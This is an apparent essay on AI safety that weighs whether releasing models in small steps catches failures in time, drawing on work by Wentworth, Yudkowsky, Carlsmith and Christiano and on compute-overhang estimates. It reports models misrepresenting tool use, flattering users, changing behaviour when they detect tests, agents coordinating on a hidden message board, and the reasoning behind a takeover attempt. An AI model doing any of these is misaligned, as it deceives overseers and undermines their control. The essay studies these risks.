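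### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has developed a test that comes closer to real use, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take real conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate their predictions were.

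They tried the simulation on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For types of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

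The method did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than assuming no change on only 11 of the 20 kinds, and it was no more accurate on average. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. The error seems to have come mostly from differences between the simulated software and the real software, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

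The researchers also found that a simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. OpenAI instead learned about it from real use. Simulated conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests than traditional tests are, which matters because models sometimes behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. A model asked to identify tests flagged nearly 99% or more of the traditional ones and about 5% of real conversations. It flagged simulated conversations at a rate close to that for real ones.

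A simulation like this would probably have caught GPT-4o's flattery, provided that the checking model did not rate flattery as highly as users did. It would have been less useful for the long-running model, because the old sessions came from models that gave up sooner. It would almost certainly have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which depended on agents finding one another.

Very rare failures are still hard to catch, even with so much data. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

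The method also depends on earlier releases, because without them OpenAI would have no recent conversations to replay. When Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent data. They warn that good results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. People might then use the new model in ways that are missing from the old conversations.

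## Failures that small steps do not expose in time

Some failures have no mild early form, and others have one that nobody recognises. These are exceptions to premise 2, which is that failures normally appear first in forms mild enough to survive. The incident at Hugging Face fit the premise, because OpenAI's agents did limited damage and the company could change its methods afterwards.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, describes several such cases in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, he writes, people succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if this also works for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, so he argues that anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on situations where it fails. Two well-known examples are a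 sudden leap in capability and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. Wentworth thinks the case for some more mundane failures is more robust because it needs fewer assumptions.

### Five kinds of failure

A failure can stay hidden because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines asking a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. It works, and he shares the plans online. He never asked whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, so he never learned that they could. Heavy use reveals rare failures, but running the generator a million more times would not reveal this one. It appears only when somebody looks for a way to make a bomb, and by then the plans are already public. A series of gradually more powerful generators would help only if an early one could be made into a weak bomb and somebody noticed.

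Other failures appear only when a system has enough power to cause them. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. As a test, Bob first serves as mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the real job, so people learn little from the trial about what he would do with an army. Promoting Bob gradually, from town to city to province, would teach them somewhat more, but somebody could still remove him at every stage except the last.

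Some harms build up too slowly for small steps to expose them in time. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but also made people less intelligent and more aggressive. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population to reveal this harm, and in effect the public became that test. Smaller steps don't shorten this delay. If a harm takes ten years to show and a developer releases a model every six months, twenty generations will come out before anyone sees what the first one did. If the developer halved the size of each step and released twice as often, forty would come out.

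Some failures also cannot be undone. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio so that they could fix problems. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The update was a small change to a system the engineers knew well, but it left them no way to correct the mistake.

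Irreversible harm doesn't always prevent people from learning. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. The designers could correct their calculations before the next test, but that didn't help the victims. AI developers who deploy iteratively can learn from a disaster like Castle Bravo, but not from one that leaves nobody able to make the correction.

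Finally, a fix may hide a fault instead of removing it. Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They soon write programs that fail without any message, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same problems as before. Wentworth thinks training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, works the same way. It removes some faults, but it also reinforces whatever faults the raters overlook.

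Wentworth calls this method "uniquely terrible", which seems too strong. The flattering version of GPT-4o showed that users' ratings can reward a fault, but OpenAI noticed the problem within days, so the training had not hidden it very well. Wentworth considers a similar objection, that real organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems and humanity has survived. He replies that it survived because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. A developer working in small steps can keep fixing symptoms without finding their cause. Each fix improves the model's record, so the developer grows more confident in the model while the underlying problem becomes harder to see.

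Trial and error can at least partly address most of these problems, but only after somebody suspects them. The executive could watch customers use the software. Doctors can measure lead in blood long before a population shows the damage, and anyone who has thought of the bomb question can ask it.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's best-known argument combines the need for power with the impossibility of undoing the result. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, he writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". The argument goes roughly like this:

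1. At some point, developers will run an AI system, or a group of systems, that could win a conflict with humanity.
2. If that system is misaligned and wins, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
3. Everything developers have learned about alignment by then comes from systems that could not have won.
4. Their methods must therefore work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tested them.

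Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem in a hundred years with unlimited retries, and that the lack of retries is what makes it so dangerous.

The first claim is a forecast about capability, and the earlier threshold argument about chimpanzees gives one reason to believe it. The second follows almost by definition. The third is the real challenge to iterative deployment, because its lessons come from systems that could not have won.

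Yudkowsky gives several reasons why those lessons may not hold. A weaker system that reasons correctly will conclude that it cannot win, so it has good reason to behave well whatever it wants. He compares testing such a system to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when the borrower can work out which sum is worth stealing. Greater intelligence also gives a system new options, and faults that an early patch suppressed may return.

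Yudkowsky also expects many problems to appear late. If AI systems begin deliberately deceiving their developers at some level of capability, and about half of alignment problems naturally appear only after that point, then those problems would first arise in systems that might already be hiding things. The figure of half is only a guess, as he says, but the argument still has some force if the true share is a quarter.

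A developer might simulate the critical moment by making a weaker AI believe that it could take over, then watching what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI that is easy enough to fool. An AI that has built a real escape route and understands it in detail is in a different situation from an AI that has read about a fictional route. Applying the result to a stronger AI would require a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested such a theory.

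Even with smaller steps, a developer can still move from a model that couldn't win a conflict to one that could. Suppose people could measure an AI system's ability to win a conflict on a scale from 0 to 100, and that it would win at anything above 73.5. A developer taking ten-point steps would cross that line between 70 and 80, while one taking one-point steps would cross it between 73 and 74. The second developer would have studied a model much more like the first dangerous one, so more of the lessons should hold. But the model it studied still couldn't have won, so nobody would know how that model would have behaved if it could. The developer probably wouldn't know where the line was, either.

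Yudkowsky makes the same point with the fall of France in 1940. The French had used what they learned in the First World War to build the Maginot Line, a chain of forts. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to send troops. The Germans came through faster. Their battalions arrived one after another, in a continuous process, but France had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

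### What small steps buy before the crossing

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) and observes that there may be no sharp line separating models that could take over from those that couldn't. The probability that an attempted takeover would succeed might rise gradually over a series of models, and a model's willingness to try would depend partly on that probability.

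This gives small steps a value that the 0-to-100 example hides. Suppose a misaligned model would gain four times as much from a successful takeover as it would lose from a failed one. If q is the probability of success, an attempt is worthwhile for the model when:

4q − (1 − q) > 0, so q > 20%

If each generation adds five percentage points to q, the first model with a reason to try has a 25% chance of success. It fails three times out of four, and people learn of a serious problem while they can still act. If one large step takes q from zero to 90%, the first attempt fails only one time in ten.

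A 25% chance of catastrophe is still far too high, and the calculation assumes that the model does not wait. A more patient model might behave well until its chance of success reached 90%, in which case the size of the steps would make no difference. Frequent releases may discourage waiting, because a model that expects to be replaced soon could lose its opportunity, but it has no such reason to act early if it expects its successor to have the same goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not patient, which is mildly encouraging about current models, though the investigation would not have revealed a patient agent.

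Carlsmith's main contribution is to ask what exactly has to go right the first time. Drinking from a new bottle of water is trivially a critical try, because someone who is wrong about whether it contains poison cannot learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People have also done hard things correctly at the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. So the argument requires both that the last step is new and that people cannot learn enough from safer versions of the problem.

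He also distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could disempower humanity, and some look easier to avoid than others.

| What could disempower humanity | What would have to happen | Prospects for avoiding the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent alone | That agent tries | Fairly good, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Several agents working together | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need AI agents to restrain other AI agents; cutting off communication between them could help |
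| Many agents acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time, perhaps during a war | Harder still, because the agents need no communication |
| Many agents acting separately over a long time | They seek power one after another, and people fail to stop them | Better than over a short time, because people can deal with each case |

On this view, small steps could both provide lessons and give the rest of the world time to strengthen its defences, so that no single system has the power to win alone. Cutting off communication may be harder than it sounds, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents built themselves a message board.

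### How much carries over

Paul Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he rejects the separate claim that people can learn nothing about alignment before then, and says Yudkowsky often conflates the two. As in his reply about chimpanzees, he expects slightly weaker systems to come first. He adds that developers keep training models to perform impressively, so training would weed out a model that hid its abilities while it waited. Developers would also keep training as intelligence gradually rose, so their methods would never have to survive one drastic change from low intelligence to high. Researchers could produce deception in small models and study it in advance.

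In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky replies that he never denied people would learn something, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics when it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Earlier experience had brought the mission close to success, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months.

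In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one reader replied that everyone accepts that something carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, that the disagreement is over how much, and that stories about space probes cannot settle that. Another pointed out that Germany also had only one try at getting past the Maginot Line, and its plan worked.

Both comments seem right. The critical-try argument shows that small steps cannot guarantee safety if AI systems become powerful enough. It doesn't show that failure is likely, which depends on how hard alignment is and how well its methods transfer. Checking how often a fix for one generation still works on the next can measure some of this, but even a perfect record would come only from models that had not yet reached that level of power.

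Christiano also concedes a point that is awkward for iterative deployment. In other fields, the makers of a product that doesn't work have to find out why. But a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force anyone to solve it until it is too late. Customers complain when an assistant deletes their files, but they have no reason to complain about one that would behave badly only if it controlled an army.

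### Using earlier models to check later ones

Earlier models may be able to help with what people cannot do alone. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) makes "AI for AI safety" central, especially AI systems that do alignment research. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes the more modest goal of becoming very good at catching and fixing misaligned models, even if nobody knows how to build an aligned one reliably.

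Small steps suit this plan because a model that people have studied for months could check one that is slightly more capable, but might not be able to assess one that is far more capable.

Wentworth objects that the person who receives the advice may not know enough to judge it. He imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder by a process that looks like witchcraft. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode. Another says the ritual lets the enemy see the castle from afar. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which adviser is right, even if he listens to them argue, and mixing the powder himself would mean following dangerous instructions from a source he has no reason to trust.

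Christiano answers that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. That is plausible for a mathematical proof or code with a clear purpose, but less so for whether a new model is hiding something, because the lord's difficulty was that he could not check. METR had a version of this problem when it used one of OpenAI's models to analyse what copies of that model had done. Barriers of the kind Anthropic proposes can correct a model only while people control the barriers. An AI system that could disable its monitors would leave its developers in the position of the Viking engineers.

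### Models that recognise tests

The dispute over what carries over would be easier to settle if models behaved the same way in tests and in real use. Many can at least tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

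These models were asked to look for tests, so their scores don't measure how often a model checks for one unprompted. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model in a 2025 study did worse than a simple human baseline. But making tests look less like exams may not help for long. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that larger models rely less on a test's format and more on its context.

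Some models mention unprompted that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases with such a remark rose from 20% to 80% during training. Other models hardly ever mention it, but this is weak evidence that they cannot recognize a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that all six of the open models they studied distinguished tests from real use in their internal activity. At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of this, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would give one.

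Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites several studies which found that models that say they are in a test refuse more requests and get inflated safety scores. When researchers directly altered the internal signal for this recognition, the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests also changed, which suggests the link is not a coincidence. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

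The findings may be compatible. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that researchers are measuring several different things under one name. A model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Recognising a test can also make a model behave better or worse than it would in real use, and it may behave worse if it thinks its actions have no consequences.

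Even an occasional effect can make good test results much less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious fault. A sound model always passes the tests, and a faulty model that cannot recognise them passes 5% of the time. Then:

chance of a fault after passing = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose that a faulty model has an 80% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout, and otherwise passes 5% of the time as before. Its overall chance of passing is 81%, so:

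chance of a fault after passing = (0.10 × 0.81) / (0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 8.3%

If a faulty model is likely to recognise a test and behave well during it, a perfect result that seemed to rule out the fault barely reduces the chance of it. Passes from ten generations of models would add little evidence if each model recognised the tests in the same way. A lesson is more likely to carry over between similar generations, but the lesson may only be that these models behave well when they detect signs of a test.

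Real use gives better evidence than tests here, which favours releasing models. A model that cannot reliably distinguish tests from real use also has some reason to behave well in both, and today's models often cannot. But ordinary customers do not give a model the chance to take over a country, so its good behaviour with them does not show what it would do if it had that chance.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

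## Compute overhang and the danger of a sudden large step

A developer that has released AI in small steps can still take a large one. If it has far more computing power than its latest model needed, it could train a successor much more capable than any model people have studied, skipping the intermediate models they would have learned from.

### What counts as an overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that exists but that developers have not yet used for frontier AI. As a ratio:

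compute overhang = largest training run possible now / largest training run so far

In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, suggests measuring a compute overhang by comparing the computing power a developer has available with the amount it used in its largest training run. If that run used 10²⁶ operations and the developer's chips could perform 10²⁷ in the same time, the overhang is tenfold, or one order of magnitude. AI Impacts counts the extra computing power as overhang only to the extent that developers could quickly use it to produce more capable models.

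Better algorithms can cause a similar jump with no extra chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives an example from chess. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The modern program Stockfish reaches the same level on a PC processor from 1994. So PCs could have played champion-level chess three years before Deep Blue won if someone had written the program.

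Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. At the traditional rate of improvement, hardware would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period, so the combined gain would be about 480-fold. Researchers call the product of physical computing power and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute".

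A finished model may also have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet. A developer can then make a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1 without a larger pretraining run.

*Hardware overhang*, from AI Impacts, describes the oldest sense of "overhang", in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody writes the software. Thousands of copies would then follow the first system almost immediately. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but needs only about 8 to run, so the training hardware alone could run 1,250 copies. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power rose 2.6-fold.

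### An argument for starting early, and an argument against relying on small steps

OpenAI used the idea in 2023 to argue for building AGI soon. Its post considered four cases, in which AGI arrives soon or late and the transition from the first AGI to far more powerful systems (the "takeoff") is slow or fast. According to *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, an online discussion that quotes the passage, many at OpenAI thought an early AGI with a slow takeoff was safest. They expected an early start to make takeoff slower "due to less of a compute overhang". While chips are scarce, nobody can build a system vastly larger than the last one, so progress has to be gradual.

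*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggests that the overhang is probably smaller now than it will be later, because new computing technology or a surge of investment could suddenly increase the supply of compute. A moratorium on large training runs would also enlarge the overhang. A month of preparation is more useful once powerful systems exist, so it may make sense to give up time now for a slower takeoff later.

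Some readers of OpenAI's post thought its argument was backwards. One pointed out that developers in 2023 could still greatly increase their spending on computing power. If AGI arrived before they had done so, the overhang would be large, because they could immediately build something much bigger. Another replied that OpenAI was probably thinking of a long delay. If everyone stopped work for ten years, chips might improve so much that an AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

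Both readers seem right, because they made different comparisons. The first compared the computing power the first AGI used with what a determined company could buy that year, and the second compared the world's hardware today with its hardware in a decade. OpenAI's argument holds only if the overhang is also small by the first comparison, and the post gives no reason to think it would be.

The same idea also supports an objection to iterative deployment. In OpenAI's argument, steps are small because computing power is scarce for everyone. A developer that could take a large step but chooses a small one creates an overhang, because the computing power it doesn't use is still there. A new chief executive, a frightened government or a thief with a copy of the code could use it. This is a problem for premise 5, that someone controls the size and timing of the steps, because that person or group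 has to keep choosing small steps for as long as the hardware exists.

### A one-year halt

A rough calculation shows how large the sudden step could be. Suppose usable computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. Every developer stops training new frontier models for a year, but chip factories and researchers carry on. When the halt ends, the largest possible training run has grown by:

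2.5 × 6 = 15

If the researchers stop too, it has grown only 2.5-fold. The table shows the jump for other lengths of halt, and how many steps are needed to cover it if each step can at most double effective compute.

| Length of halt | Jump if research continues | Steps | Jump if research stops | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9-fold | 2 | 1.6-fold | 1 |
| 1 year | 15-fold | 4 | 2.5-fold | 2 |
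| 2 years | 225-fold | 8 | 6.3-fold | 3 |

After a one-year halt, the limit on effective compute keeps rising while developers take steps to catch up. If they take four steps in the following year, one every three months, they increase effective compute 16-fold, but hardware and research raise the limit another 15-fold. The developers finish the year with an overhang of about 14-fold, almost as large as when they started. To use it up within the year, they would need eight steps, or one about every six and a half weeks, which would leave very little time to study each model. Otherwise they would have to keep a large overhang indefinitely and trust one another not to use it.

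The 2.5 figure comes from Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), in which Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about that factor every year since 2024. This is a rough stand-in for training compute, because it counts new chips rather than all those in use, and much of that hardware goes to serving customers. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Individual companies can grow faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You puts the annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

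The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to estimate how quickly developers learned to get the same capability from less computation. Other estimates are much lower. Hernandez and Brown found that the efficiency of image classifiers improved only about 1.7-fold a year, though in the 2010s and on one task. A one-year halt would allow a jump of about 4-fold at their rate, and 24-fold at Ho and colleagues' rate with fourfold growth in hardware.

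Multiplying the two rates also assumes they are independent, and they probably aren't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers who could run only small experiments during a halt might discard such a design. If they kept it, much of its benefit would arrive at once when large runs resumed. Davidson thinks the effect is small over a single year. In his illustration, a company that tripled its training compute measured a gain of about 3.3-fold, compared with the 2.5-fold it would have measured with compute held constant.

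Fifteen times the effective compute does not make a model fifteen times as capable. If developers caught up fully after a one-year halt, their first new model would improve on its predecessor by about as much as models ordinarily improve in a year. Before 2026, a year's improvement was about 14 points on Anthropic's index, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

### Whether progress would catch up

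The calculation assumes that developers could use all the accumulated hardware and research as soon as the halt ended. *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts this with a model in which progress resumes at its old rate, so that a one-year halt delays everything by a year. The essay places the truth somewhere between the two and gives reasons why full catch-up is unlikely. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a team that had managed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, which a halt would prevent. A halt would also interrupt the supply of new models, which help with research and bring in the revenue, investors and talented staff needed to build the next ones.

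There is little historical evidence that a technology jumps ahead after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines several hundred graphs of technological progress. It looks for cases where a steady trend paused for an outside reason, then progress quickly returned to the old trend because some important input had improved in the meantime. It finds no good example.

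The nearest case was the land speed record, which stopped improving in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite return to the old trend, and another pause followed. Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three design changes at once. A later follow-up, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, considered the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. Something similar may have happened to the American fleet but not to other great powers' fleets, and the size of a navy mostly depends on how threatened a country feels.

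AI Impacts suggests three reasons why such jumps are rare. First, temporary bans tend to last or to leave strict rules behind. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with detailed restrictions, and the rules are still stricter than before the halt. Second, a ban can drive away investors and students, who don't all return when it ends. Third, AI developers are among the main customers for advanced chips, so if they stopped building models, manufacturers would have less reason to improve the chips.

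A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may be unusual. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates during a pause. AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. The land speed record is consistent with this, because jet engines improved without racing cars, which were a negligible part of their market.

How much a halt would reduce demand for chips depends on what it covers. AI Impacts considered a five-year worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities, which would badly hurt chip sales. A halt on new frontier models alone would let companies keep serving existing ones to more than a billion people. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the supply of hardware to produce it. Manufacturers would probably keep expanding through a one-year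 halt on new frontier models, so the argument that lower demand would slow hardware growth is weaker for the kind of halt people now discuss most. The argument that bans last is also weaker for a voluntary halt, which could collapse quickly if one company left.

*Against argument from overhang risk* treats a shortage of chips as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause, since a pause would not remove every bottleneck. A commenter answered that after a three-year pause, three more generations of graphics cards, each four times as good, would let the same money buy 64 times as much computing power. That seems far too high. You's 2.5-fold annual growth would give only about 16-fold over three years, and part of that growth comes from higher spending. But the commenter is right that a shortage today could be followed by a surplus later. Even during a shortage, a company can take chips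 away from its customers and use them for training.

A halt may do no harm even if AI development fully catches up afterwards. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that an overhang makes a pause worse than no pause from the claim that it makes a pause less useful than people hope. In the worked example with full catch-up, the world reaches the same level of capability on the same date as it would have without the halt. People gain a year to study the old model but lose the chance to study the intermediate models. The halt does harm if they would have learned more from those models than from the extra year. That is plausible if most lessons come from new kinds of failure, but less so if a developer already has more warning signs than it has followed up, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

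### Why Yudkowsky and Soares reject the early start

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that developers should hurry to avoid an overhang. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* they object partly because of the threshold effects described earlier. They add that even if all the world's hardware were in use, it would not stay scarce for long. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb, so they argue that there must be enormous room to make AI more efficient. An AI that found such improvements would let the same hardware run many more copies. Alternatively, training might need the most hardware, in which case the end of the training run would free the chips to run copies.

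Their other objection is that building more capable models sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make AI care about what its designers want. This goes too far if it means that researchers learn nothing from new models, since OpenAI learned a good deal from its long-running model. But it does identify a gap in the 2023 argument. Hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, and some of that research may need years of sequential work even with better models to study.

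OpenAI's own spending is also hard to reconcile with its reasoning. A company that feared a large stock of chips would presumably not want to add to it, yet Altman went on to seek money for chip manufacturing and to build computing capacity on a vast scale. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the argument was an excuse. OpenAI could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang. That addresses the concern about idle hardware, but the capacity to run many copies of a model still grows with every chip installed. Nor does it address the concern about training if the company can reassign its chips at will. The spending suggests that the argument had little influence on what OpenAI did, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

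### When most of the progress comes from algorithms

The argument about scarce hardware has a bigger problem in 2026. In December Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. In the worked example, algorithms likewise account for about two-thirds of the nearly four doublings each year.

Scarce chips therefore do much less to keep steps small than OpenAI suggested in 2023. A factory takes years to build and delivers its chips gradually, but a better training method can apply to all existing hardware as soon as somebody finds it. Starting early does not protect against that. The two halves of the table differ so much because a halt on large training runs that leaves research alone lets most of the growth continue. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly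 grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Hardware still matters, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose a company that has stopped large training runs gives the spare chips to its researchers, doubling their computing power for experiments. Software progress then runs about 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45), and a year of it raises efficiency nearly 12-fold instead of sixfold. The jump after the halt becomes about 29-fold. *Cruxes for overhang* questions whether companies can so easily replace progress from larger training runs with software progress, partly because some improvements appear only in large runs. Still, a halt that did not limit research compute could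 make the eventual step larger.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations also suggests a large overhang already exists. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, as You reports, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A tenth of that annual amount would fund a training run almost 30 times as large as one of 10²⁶ operations.

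This estimate is rough because Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, the chips would have to be connected in the right way, and the company might not have enough good data for such a run. But even an overhang a third of that size would allow a large step with no halt beforehand. Anthropic seems to keep its training runs this small because it expects a better return from using its chips for customers and experiments, and it could change its mind.

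The disclosure also matters for enforcing a halt by monitoring large data centres. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN worries that unmonitored hardware may already be enough to train a dangerous model, and another commenter infers that a pause could not last as long as its designers hoped. Vladimir Nesov replies that the most capable models probably needed more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a developer using the better methods of 2026 could match it with about 10²⁶. On the assumptions above, that would take about 32,000 H100s running for three months. If research continued through another year of halted training and efficiency rose sixfold, about 5,400 H100s would be enough.

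## Competition and the time left between steps

In the overhang example, every developer stopped and started together. Real companies set their own schedules while watching one another, so a developer that wants to study each model properly may have only as much time as its rivals' schedules allow. This is a problem for premise 5, that someone controls the size and timing of the steps.

### Small steps that come too quickly

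A step can be small and still teach nothing if the next one follows before anyone has understood the first. For lessons that take a long time to learn, the size of each step hardly matters:

gap when a study ends = pace of progress × length of the study

Before 2026, the frontier rose about 14 points a year on Anthropic's index. At that pace, by the end of a six-month study of a new model, the frontier is 7 points ahead of that model, whether the company took one step of 7 points or seven steps of 1. At twice the pace, the gap is 14 points. Smaller steps help with lessons people can learn between one step and the next.

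OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days, but other lessons take longer. Anthropic (2026) describes supporting a large laboratory trial on whether its models raise the risk of biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Testing more often doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment every three months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this pushed its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of more thorough ones and better methods. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months' worth of improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute.

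### How long the intervals are

The release dates of two series of flagship models show how much time people have had.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model in the series |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
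| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |

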